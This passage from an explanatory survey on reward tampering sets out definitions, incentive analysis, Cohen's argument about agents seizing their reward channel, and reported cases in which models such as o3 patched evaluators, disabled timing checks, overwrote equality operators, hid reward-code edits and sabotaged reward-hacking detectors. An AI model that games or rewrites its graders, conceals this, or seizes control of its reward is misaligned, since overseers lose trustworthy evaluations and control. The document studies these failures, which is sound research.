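An investigator who has an earlier copy of the reward function and a record of its inputs can investigate a suspicious reward by running the copy on those inputs. If the copy gives a different score from the one the agent received, something changed the function or its output. If the scores match, the investigator can compare the input with the world. A false input points to input tampering, while an accurate one means that the function itself gave too much reward. Like any comparison with a trusted copy, this method misses blocked corrections and proves little under online reward modelling.

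The criterion is also a matter of degree. A coding agent's workspace is made of files, so an investigator can copy it and rerun every step that leads to the score. All of those steps could then count as the reward function. A human judge poses the opposite problem, because a person who has already read an answer can't score it afresh. Both are common ways to evaluate language models, so the criterion gives little help in some of the cases where people most need it.

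### Disputed cases

The classifications below assume that the user was relying on the agent not to do these things.

| What the agent does | Most natural classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes the answers to visible tests | Reward gaming | Little, if the tests run unaltered |
| Edits the tests | Reward function tampering | If only the program that runs the tests counts as the function, the test files are input |
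| Changes the rubric that a judge applies | Reward function tampering | If a rubric arrives with each answer, it may count as input |
| Falsifies a log that a scorer reads | Input tampering | If the log holds the finished score, changing it is wireheading |
| Plants an instruction for a language-model judge in its answer | Reward gaming | If the judge stores the instruction and applies it later, the function has changed |
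| Persuades a human judge | Any of the three | It depends on what changes in the judge's mind |

Hard-coding is the easiest of these to classify. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests language-model agents on tasks that offer shortcuts, and separates special-casing visible tests from tampering, which covers changes to evaluation code or state. Hard-coding isn't tampering in the sense used here either, because the tests run as written and correctly record that the program passed them. The distinction also matters in practice, because hidden tests can catch hard-coded answers but do little against an agent that can edit the program that runs them.

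A falsified log is harder to classify, because the answer depends on which code counts as the reward function. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) study agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the code that runs them, tests new versions and decides which to keep. In their opening example, two edited lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. If the reward function is the code that measures accuracy, the edit overwrites its output, which is wireheading. If the reward function is the later step that reads the saved figure and chooses a version, the edit fakes its input.

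Suppose an agent writes "award full marks" inside an answer. This is gaming, because the judge's weights and grading instructions stay the same and the judge receives exactly what the agent wrote. Running the judge again on the same text would probably give the same inflated score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also classifies inputs crafted to trick a reward model as gaming. If every input that changed how a function responds counted as changing the function, little would be left to call gaming. Still, the objection that the planted sentence replaces the grading instructions, effectively making the judge a different function for that one answer, has some force, because a language model reads its instructions and the answer as one stream of text.

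The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper classifies a similar trick as input tampering. Other researchers had found that strips of tape on a stop sign could make an image classifier label it as a speed limit of 45. Everitt and Hutter imagine a factory robot that puts up coloured tape so that its reward network detects all the boxes in the right places. The camera accurately records the tape, so the robot has faked an input only if the network that recognises boxes counts as part of the sensors rather than the reward function.

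When the judge is human, all three can happen in one conversation. If the agent falsely reports that the boxes are in place, it is tampering with the input. If it writes in a confident tone that the judge has always overrated, it exploits an existing flaw in the reward function. If it convinces the judge that the position of the boxes doesn't matter, the judge will apply a different standard to later scores, so the agent has changed the reward function.

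One well-known case could be classed as gaming, input tampering or feedback tampering. An agent that had to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, so that the people rating it thought it had succeeded. Everitt and Hutter listed this in 2019 as a real example of input tampering, while Krakovna and colleagues present it as gaming that arose from inaccurate human feedback. Because the ratings also trained a reward model, the case counts as feedback tampering too under the 2021 definition, provided the user was relying on the raters being able to see whether the hand held anything.

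### What depends on the boundary

Whether an agent is tampering with the reward function or faking its inputs depends on which steps between the world and the reward count as part of the function. Taping a picture to a camera lens is reward function tampering if the function includes the lens. If the function is only the final addition, almost everything an agent might corrupt is input. The agent's behaviour, its observed reward and the harm to the user are the same under either definition.

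This is a defect for anyone who counts incidents, because two teams could examine the same runs and report very different rates of tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao provide some evidence that classifying an edit is harder than noticing it. They had a language model plant harmful and harmless edits in records of real self-improvement runs. Other models then had to say whether each edit was tampering, which of five functions of the harness it affected and which of seven obligations it violated. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5, was right about whether an edit was tampering 90.4% of the time, but right about the function only 47.6% of the time and the obligation 49.5%. Some of the labels are similar, which may partly explain the lower scores.

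Whether a failure counts as tampering depends on where a team draws the boundary of the reward function, but this matters less to someone who has to repair the system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. A team can therefore draw the boundary so that the function includes whatever the team can lock, copy and compare with a backup. Another team may draw it elsewhere, and neither is wrong as long as both state their choice before they start counting cases.

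### What other authors mean by these words

*Reward hacking* is the usual umbrella term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used it in 2016 for both exploiting flaws and overwriting reward functions, and a 2017 paper by Everitt and others called the same thing *reward corruption*. *Reward tampering*, without the word "function", is narrower than both terms but usually includes corrupting the reward function's inputs.

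| Term and source | Gaming an unchanged function with true inputs | Tampering with the function | Tampering with its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reward hacking" in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Specification gaming" in Krakovna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Reward tampering" in Everitt and Hutter, both versions | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Reward function tampering" in Everitt and Hutter, 2021 version | No | Yes | No |

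Recent usage is looser. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward tampering among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. The survey later classes reward tampering as an attack on the agent's environment, alongside rewritten tests, logging exploits and camera-angle tricks, and puts manipulating a judge in a different class. Because it sorts attacks by where they happen, it often groups tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input together.

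*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses a rule that doesn't depend on what the model changed. An output $\hat o$ to a question $q$ counts as reward hacking if

$$r_m(q, \hat o) > r_t(q, \hat o),$$

where $r_m$ is the misspecified reward and $r_t$ the true one. The rule is easy to automate when an experimenter has both rewards. But as in the grid, a gap between the two rewards doesn't show whether the agent tampered.

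Wang, Zhang and Shao use *harness tampering* to mean edits to how a self-improving agent runs, scores, selects and records its versions, and to what it passes on to later ones. Like the 2021 definition of reward function tampering, their labels apply regardless of what the agent intended or whether it gained. But their labels also cover failures that need not affect any reward, such as crediting a result to the wrong version.

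The *alignment tampering* that Hahm and colleagues study usually resembles feedback tampering, because the language model skews its own reward model. But in one experiment they used unbiased reward models from other sources, sampled several answers from the language model and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers they sampled, the more often the one they kept was biased, because the language model's biased answers tended to be its better ones. The reward models stayed the same and received the answers unaltered, so by the distinctions used here this is gaming at most.

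## Why a reward maximiser has a reason to tamper

An agent has a reason to tamper, in the sense used here, if tampering would bring it more observed reward than doing its task. Everitt and Hutter claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have such a reason. Whether a particular agent does have one, and acts on it, depends on four premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by the observed reward it expects from them.
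2. Its actions can affect the implemented reward function.
3. The changed function would pay more than honest work, after allowing for the cost and risk of changing it.
4. The agent can find this out, by reasoning or by trial and error.

The argument needs all four premises. A chess program in a sealed simulator can't affect its reward function, so it has no reason to tamper, however badly it was designed. Engineers can often tell by inspecting a system whether it can affect its reward function. It is much harder to find out whether a trained model chooses its actions by expected reward, and researchers disagree about it.

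### The path test

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow from one variable to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Such a diagram helps identify *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through $X$, to a reward.

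One example is a system that recommends posts and gets reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it could show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system's decision can't affect them, so changing them can't be an instrumental goal.

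For reward function tampering, $X$ is the reward parameter. In Everitt and Hutter's diagram, these two paths pass through it:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3.$$

The second path exists because a changed reward function usually stays changed. The designers want the agent to use the path through the state instead of either of these.

The formal definition behind the test isolates what the agent gains through $X$ alone. Let $U$ be the agent's total reward under a best policy, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the total if everything else stayed the same but $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, given what it knows when it decides, the expected totals differ under every best policy:

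$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

The rocks-and-diamonds grid illustrates this. Suppose one diamond and two rocks are already in the goal area, the weights are correct, and the agent is standing next to the rock tile with one reward left to collect. As before, stepping onto the tile flips the rock weight and gives the agent a reward of 3, while staying put gives it −1. If we keep the agent on the tile but give the rock weight the value it would have had if the agent had stayed put, the reward drops from 3 to −1, so the agent has an incentive to control $\Theta_2$. If we instead move the agent back and leave the weight flipped, the reward is still 3. The whole gain of 4 therefore comes from changing the reward function, and none of it from the agent's position.

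### Why a diagram can't prove that the goal is there

An arrow only means that one variable *can* depend on another. Suppose a modeller draws an arrow from the agent's action to the reward parameter, but the parameter is on a read-only chip. The agent gains nothing from that path. It would also gain nothing if the only weight it could flip were for an object that isn't on the map.

The theorem guarantees that for every diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards gives the agent the incentive, but the real system may not have those values. Without such a path, no choice of values produces the incentive. Everitt and Hutter therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

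Even that conclusion depends on the diagram having the right arrows. Someone who modelled the Super Mario console without knowing about its code-execution bug would leave out the arrow from button presses to the score program, and would wrongly rule out wireheading. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller has to know the causal relationships, and that a diagram can't show the relative strength of incentives. Their theorem also covers only a single decision, so the modeller has to treat a longer episode as one choice of policy or fix the agent's later choices in advance.

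The test also ignores side effects. The cleaning robot that accidentally unplugs its reward computer may have no instrumental goal to do so.

### When changing the function pays

Whether tampering is worthwhile depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. Suppose honest work pays $h$ per step for $n$ steps. Changing the function takes $k$ unpaid steps and succeeds with probability $q$, after which the agent gets $g$ per step. If it fails, the user switches the agent off and it gets nothing. Tampering then has the higher expected reward if

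$$q\,g\,(n-k) > h\,n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{h}{g}\cdot\frac{n}{n-k}.$$

In the grid, honest work earned a reward of 1 per step and flipping the rock weight earned 3. If the flip takes four steps, the agent needs a 56% chance of success for tampering to be worthwhile in a ten-step episode, but only 35% in a hundred-step episode. The threshold never falls below one third, so a user who catches two thirds of all attempts removes the incentive to tamper, however long the episode. This result depends on tampering earning only 3 per step. If the agent could set its reward to 1,000 per step, as an agent that overwrites a number in memory might, a success rate slightly above 0.1% would be enough in a long episode.

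The gap between $g$ and $h$ can also come from the choice between two ordinary reward functions. In the gridworld of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, an agent is supposed to ask a parent which career to pursue. The "banker" reward function gives 10 for reaching a pile of money, and the "doctor" reward function gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Every other turn gives a reward of −0.1. An agent that can influence which function it learns can therefore gain about 9 by learning the banker function. The experiments use this gridworld to illustrate agents that learn the wrong thing, "learn" what they already know, or refuse to learn at all.

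Everitt and Hutter note in a footnote that an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with a reward function that already gives maximal reward in every state. In the formula, $g$ is then no larger than $h$, and the required probability is above 1. This exception has little practical use, since a reward that never varies can't teach an agent anything.

The exception is also narrower than the footnote suggests, because it holds only if the reward function would stay at its maximum without the agent's help. A user who discovers that the function gives everything the maximum reward will want to fix it. That would lower the agent's reward, so an agent that foresees the fix gains by blocking it.

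### A box that displays a number

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could end up tampering just by trying to work out what its reward depends on. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the usual worry about badly chosen goals doesn't apply. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

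The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The *distal* hypothesis holds that the reward equals the number on the box. The *proximal* hypothesis holds that it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both predict the same data $D$:

$$P(D \mid \text{distal}) = P(D \mid \text{proximal}).$$

More data of this kind can't change the agent's odds between the two hypotheses. But the agent could hold a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If its reward then goes to 1 while the box still shows 0.6, the distal hypothesis is wrong.

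The agent can't arrive at the hypothesis the designers wanted by ruling out the alternatives, because every reward it observes has come through the camera. In the words of the abstract, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". An earlier paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has a similar pair of hypotheses, in which the world outputs either the reward the operator gives or the reward the computer has stored.

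An agent that accepts the proximal hypothesis gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and keeping everyone else away from it. Cohen defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He also describes cases in which the assumptions could fail.

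| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | A narrow agent that plays one game well without considering where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | An agent built to be pessimistic about what it doesn't know |
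| It has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about Earth and a computer's memory |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | An agent that counts only its next few rewards, or that has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out taking over the reward channel, some course of action probably achieves it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator for the whole episode |
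| It can beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win | An agent that isn't much more capable than the people opposing it |

The second, third and fourth rows interact, and a small calculation shows how. Let $p$ be the agent's initial probability for the proximal hypothesis and $h$ its honest reward per step. A test takes $c$ steps, during which it earns nothing. If the proximal hypothesis is true, assume that the agent can then get the maximum reward of 1 at each of the remaining steps. The test is worthwhile when

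$$p\,(1-h)(n-c) > c\,h.$$

With $h = 0.6$, $c = 5$ and $p = 1\%$, the agent should run the test if it has more than 755 steps left. If $p$ is one in a billion, as it might be for the chess program, the agent would need about 7.5 billion steps. A long horizon can therefore justify the test even when $p$ is very small. The calculation favours tampering because it assumes that the agent loses no reward in taking control once it knows the truth.

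### Objections to the box argument

The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggest that during training, the designers could hold paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would have to send that message somehow, for example by pressing a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera records while nobody is pressing the button, which again fits all the data. But this hypothesis is more complicated, and Cohen allows that enough such complications might lead an agent to ignore it from the start. That seems like a promising weakness in the argument, and he would like people to look into it.

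Another objection is that putting paper in front of a camera is input tampering, not reward function tampering. Cohen thinks reward function tampering is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to learn a model of the function, so it won't represent its actions as changing the function.

This objection applies to agents whose planning treats a known reward function as fixed, but not to the agent with the box, which receives only a stream of numbers and has to infer where they come from. One of its hypotheses may be that reward is whatever a certain memory cell contains, and acting on that hypothesis would be wireheading. The argument therefore covers both kinds of tampering, although the famous example illustrates only one.

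The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to disaster. People would turn off an agent that did something noticeable but not decisive, so Cohen expects a capable agent with a long horizon to secure control over people first. In his essay, he adds up his probabilities for every way of avoiding this and gets at least a 39% chance of existential catastrophe. The probabilities are personal guesses that he describes as biased towards optimism, and one can accept that an agent would have a reason to tamper without accepting that figure. According to the blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), Cohen and others later argued in *Science* for banning certain uses of AI, and were particularly worried about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

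The most discussed objection is to the idea that the agent is trying to get reward. A commenter on Cohen's essay compares the agent to a monk who has the right hypothesis about reward, that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

### Is reward what a trained agent seeks?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes this case at length. The essay is about *policy-gradient* methods that use no model of the world. These adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The resulting policy need not represent reward, let alone aim for it.

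In Turner's example, a robot gets reward from a button press whenever it puts trash in a bin. Its network is processing trash, bins and arm movements at the time, so training strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later learns that the button produces the reward, training has never strengthened a tendency to act on predictions about reward. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again. If the robot steers towards clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can predict that pressing it would eventually turn it into a robot that doesn't clean.

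Turner points out that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

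This is a good argument against the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward seekers *by definition*. It is weaker as a prediction, because in real training the reward doesn't always match the task. If a faulty test sometimes passes wrong code, a policy that tracks what the test accepts gets more reward than one that tracks correct code, so training will favour it. That policy still needn't care about the reward number itself, but it is closer to doing so, and each further error in the grader may move it a little closer.

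Some agents, such as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner with the delusion box, satisfy the premise by design. Turner accepts that AIXI, the best-known idealised planner of this sort, does too, and that it would wirehead unless its reward function were something like a constant. But he doesn't think AIXI resembles the systems people will train.

Cohen thinks it does, at least in one respect. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts to find out what raises the score, and then do that. Cohen sees no real difference between this and deliberately optimising reward. Once the agent has learned that the strategy works in new games, it would have grounds to try it elsewhere. Turner's side can answer that people also chase high scores in games without wanting to stimulate their own dopamine systems. Cohen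 replies that people have many innate drives that they didn't acquire through reinforcement, so they are a poor guide to an agent trained only by reinforcement.

Both sides have a point, but I think the game example supports a weaker claim than Cohen's argument requires. It shows only that a general agent must be *able* to treat a signal as evidence of what to pursue. An agent could treat the score on the screen this way without ever doing the same with the register where its trainers store the reward.

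### What language models add to the dispute

Language models complicate Turner's argument, and the 2022 essay left pretrained models for later analysis. The trash robot has no concept of reward when training begins, but a language model has read about reward functions, graders and wireheading before its first step of reinforcement learning. If it sometimes reasons about how its answers will be graded, and the resulting answers score better, training can strengthen that reasoning from the start. Turner has since given up the argument that reward-focused reasoning would come too late to matter, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that mainly seeks reward.

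*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how an AI might start to seek reward after training. During training, it presumably cannot tamper with its reward mechanism. Later, it may reason about where its past rewards came from, reinterpret them as the output of that mechanism, and behave very differently once it can take control of the mechanism. The paper compares this to training a bear with fish, where the reward mechanism is the human who hands over the fish.

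The same paper notes that frontier models have shown weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. *Satisfied, Not Solving*, from November 2026, cites a finding that language models trained in environments with exploitable flaws can generalise to tampering with their own reward. These results don't settle the present dispute, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A model that edits a test file may be repeating something that earlier training rewarded, trying to show the user a passing result, or pursuing reward. Even if its written reasoning mentions "reward", the word may be shorthand for doing well.

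Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition suggests a better test, which would have to offer an agent that choice in many different settings, including some unlike anything in training. Recent benchmarks weren't designed for this. Thaman's 2026 benchmark and the labels that Wang, Zhang and Shao used in the same year classify what an agent did, not why. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore much stronger for the claim that trained models can tamper than for any claim about whether they seek reward.

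The distinction matters most in new situations. If someone locks the test files, a model that seeks reward could move on to the grading server, while a model that edits test files out of habit probably won't.

An agent that doesn't care about reward may still have a reason to tamper. A footnote in Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control over the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. The trash robot, for example, might hide the button from a user who plans to retrain it as a lawnmower. This is feedback tampering if the user was relying on being able to retrain it. Showing that trained agents don't seek reward would therefore remove only one of the reasons to tamper.

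### Finding the exploit without foresight

According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the learning algorithms of the time couldn't wirehead, mainly because they weren't smart enough to understand their own architecture. But a learner can end up using an exploit without understanding it. Everitt and Hutter quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that competence often comes before comprehension.

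*Q-learning* is a good test case because the basic version has no model of the world and doesn't plan. It keeps a table that estimates the future reward of every action in every state. It adjusts one entry after each step and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random move. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) put such a learner in a gridworld where some tiles gave true reward and others gave a corrupted reward that was much too high. The learner spent almost all its time on a corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was 0.923, while its average true reward was about 0.0085. Adding more tiles with true reward didn't help.

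An agent that chose more randomly among high-reward options got a similar observed reward and a much higher true reward, so the problem came from always choosing the highest observed reward. But the corrupt tile only misreported the reward, and the learner didn't change a reward function. The experiment is evidence that a simple learner will settle on a spot that overstates its reward once it has found one, but weaker evidence that such a learner will find a way to alter its reward code.

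Related experiments suggest that simple learners are also vulnerable to distracting rewards, though the results are less uniform. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes a test in which agents were rewarded for curiosity and could change the channel on a "noisy TV". The TV's endless novelty drastically slowed their learning, although some still reached the real goal. The paper also cites work on the video game Snake, where Q-learning agents develop "addictive" behaviour towards a drug-like reward only under certain parameter settings.

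The more steps an exploit takes, the less likely a learner is to find it by chance. If an agent has four possible moves and an exploit requires one exact sequence of $k$ moves, a random attempt succeeds with probability $4^{-k}$. This is 1 in 16 for two moves, about 1 in a million for ten, and about 1 in $10^{18}$ for thirty. An agent acting at random could easily reach a tile on the floor of a small grid, but would practically never trigger a bug that needs a long and exact sequence of button presses.

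Turner uses a similar point against the theorems that reinforcement learning converges on the best policy. These theorems typically require the agent to try every action in every state, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. He agrees that an agent that hits the reward button early in training will become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

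A learner is much more likely to discover tampering when partial steps are rewarded. An agent that is halfway through a code exploit usually gets no reward for it. But a slightly more flattering answer may get a slightly better rating, so a learner can reach serious feedback tampering through a series of small improvements. I therefore expect blind learners to find feedback tampering more easily than wireheading, at least where the code is reasonably well protected. Language models also start with information from their training data, such as what a test file is, so their exploration isn't random and some long sequences of actions are far more likely than $4^{-k}$ would suggest.

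Training doesn't always reinforce an exploit that a model has discovered. The Olmo 3 developers' algorithm reinforces answers that score above average. Suppose one of four answers tampers and raises only its own score to 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so training strengthens the tampering. If the same answer changes the shared grader so that all four get 1, every answer equals the average and training strengthens none of them. Similarly, an answer that misleads a rater may improve the scores that a retrained reward model gives in the next round, but the algorithm credits those scores to the later answers. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ exists, but trial and error can't teach a model to exploit it if $R_2$ never counts towards $A_1$.

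Evolutionary algorithms look ahead even less. They try out many variants of a policy, keep the ones with the highest scores and mutate them. There appear to be no published tests that directly give such an algorithm a tile for changing its own reward, so the rest of this paragraph is only reasoning. Selection compares total scores over a whole run, so a mutant that flips its reward weight early and does well afterwards would have an advantage even if the higher rewards came much later, whereas Q-learning has to pass those rewards back through its table one step at a time. But if the whole population shares a single reward function, one mutant's tampering raises the other variants' scores too, so selection doesn't favour it.

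A learner without foresight will therefore learn to tamper only if it can find an exploit by accident and the exploit increases its own reward. Designers can prevent this during training by keeping the reward function out of the learner's reach. This precaution would be less effective against the kind of agent that Cohen and Turner disagree about, because that agent could work out where its reward comes from without ever having touched the button.

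## Language models that altered their own scoring

Language models have rewritten graders, disabled timers and falsified records that they expected a grader to read. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which a program scores the model's work but the score isn't used to train the model. The scorer stands in for the implemented reward function, so changing it counts as tampering only by extension, and only if the user was relying on the model to leave it alone.

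### From flattery to a reward file

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned petty forms of cheating would go on to edit its own reward function. Their paper, *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, describes a "curriculum" of training environments, each rewarding more serious cheating than the last. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views, which is reward gaming. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete, which is input tampering if the grader reads the checklist.

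At the end of the curriculum, the researchers put the model in an environment, used only for testing, where it had access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, the model edited the code to increase its reward, and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. In an example on Anthropic's page, the model makes the function always return a perfect score of 100 and doesn't tell the user. This is wireheading in the narrow sense because the model changed the reward code itself.

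A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. The rate after the curriculum was 137 in 100,000, so the curriculum clearly made tampering more common, though still rare.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, which suggests that the mildest and the most serious cheating were connected in the model. Some tampering remained, however, so a developer who had fixed the flattery, the only part most users would notice, could not assume that the other cheating had stopped.

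The experiment left a large part of the theory of tampering untested, because the researchers never trained the model in the environment with the editable code. An edit there could not earn reward that would make further edits more likely. The study therefore shows that a model will sometimes edit a file it takes to be its reward function, but it doesn't show a model taking control of its own training.

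The researchers also made tampering easier than usual. They deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how often ordinary models of the time would tamper in realistic conditions.

### A patched evaluator and a stopped clock

A year later, models were tampering with graders without having been trained on any such curriculum. METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI agents can do, ran OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks that METR had tried to make robust to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several runs in which o3 targeted the scoring code.

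In one task, o3 was asked to solve problems from programming contests. It replaced the evaluator in the computer's memory with a stand-in, then submitted a trivial program for each problem. The stand-in reported success for every program, so this is reward function tampering under almost any choice of boundary.

In another task, o3 was asked to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The grader compared the program's result with a known correct answer and measured how long it took. o3's program searched the running grader for the answer it had already computed and returned that instead of doing the computation. The program also disabled the command that makes the grader wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time.

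These two tricks belong in different categories. Returning the grader's own answer is gaming, because the grader works as written and the answer is correct. Disabling the wait gives the grader a false measurement of time. This seems better classed as function tampering, because the disabled command was part of the grader's own procedure, though one could treat the clock as a sensor and call it input tampering.

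A third trick is harder to classify as gaming or tampering. Instead of an array of numbers, o3 returned an object with its own comparison rule, which made it equal to anything, so the grader's check against the correct answer always succeeded. A clean copy of the grader would give the same object the same perfect score, which points to gaming. But if an investigator had recorded only the numbers in the object, the clean copy would give them a failing score, which points to tampering. METR describes o3 as having overwritten the equality operator, and most programmers would probably see it that way.

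METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

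The true rates may well be higher. On HCAST, METR had another model look for cheating and then checked that model's reports by hand. On RE-Bench, METR started with runs that had implausibly high scores, which misses failed attempts to cheat, but it then read every run in the task families where it had found cheating. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods caught two cases, the monitoring model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one.

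Misunderstanding the task can explain only some of this behavior. After one exploit, METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all 10 times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

METR also varied the instructions for one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Instructions not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, 14 of the 20 first responses still contained such a plan. METR acknowledges that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 could probably detect this.

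People who attempted the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR notes in a footnote that none of these scores were used to train o3. It attributes the cheating to a habit that o3 learned in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried over to similar-looking tests. In many runs of the programming-contest task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. This supports METR's explanation, because an agent that understood how this grader worked would have had no reason to look for them.

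### When the exploit earns reward

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced in training what METR had to infer had happened. They taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that the researchers knew were exploitable.

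The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It could end the test program with a code that signals success before any test could fail. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, much as o3 did. It could also add a configuration file that made the test framework report failures as passes.

Changing the report is the clearest case of function tampering, because the tests run and fail but the score records a pass. Ending the program early is input tampering if the grader is only the program that reads the success code. If the grader includes the tests, ending early is function tampering, because the model has stopped part of the reward function from running.

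These graders supplied the reward that trained the model, unlike the file in the 2024 curriculum, so a successful exploit made further exploits more likely. This study therefore comes closer than the other Anthropic experiment to the problem that Everitt and Hutter describe. However, the researchers had supplied both the idea and the opportunity, so the model didn't discover the exploits from scratch.

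More surprisingly, the trained model also misbehaved in ways that had nothing to do with passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about other goals, and it cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained on tasks where it acted as an agent.

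This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompts told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, even though the model still exploited them. So the harm seems to come from learning the exploit as something forbidden, rather than from learning the exploit itself. This makes some sense under the definition by intended-RF conditions, since a model with permission to exploit a grader no longer makes the user's assumptions false.

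### A model that grades its own work

In these studies, the model had to find a way around a grader. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* removes that obstacle by using the model's own grade as its reward. The model writes an answer $y$ and then gives it a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, so that

$$R_t = g, \qquad R^*_t = \text{the actual quality of } y.$$

The paper proves that inflating the grade pays. Suppose an honest answer earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1, and each later reward counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before it. Giving itself full marks at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. One honest step followed by the best possible play is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

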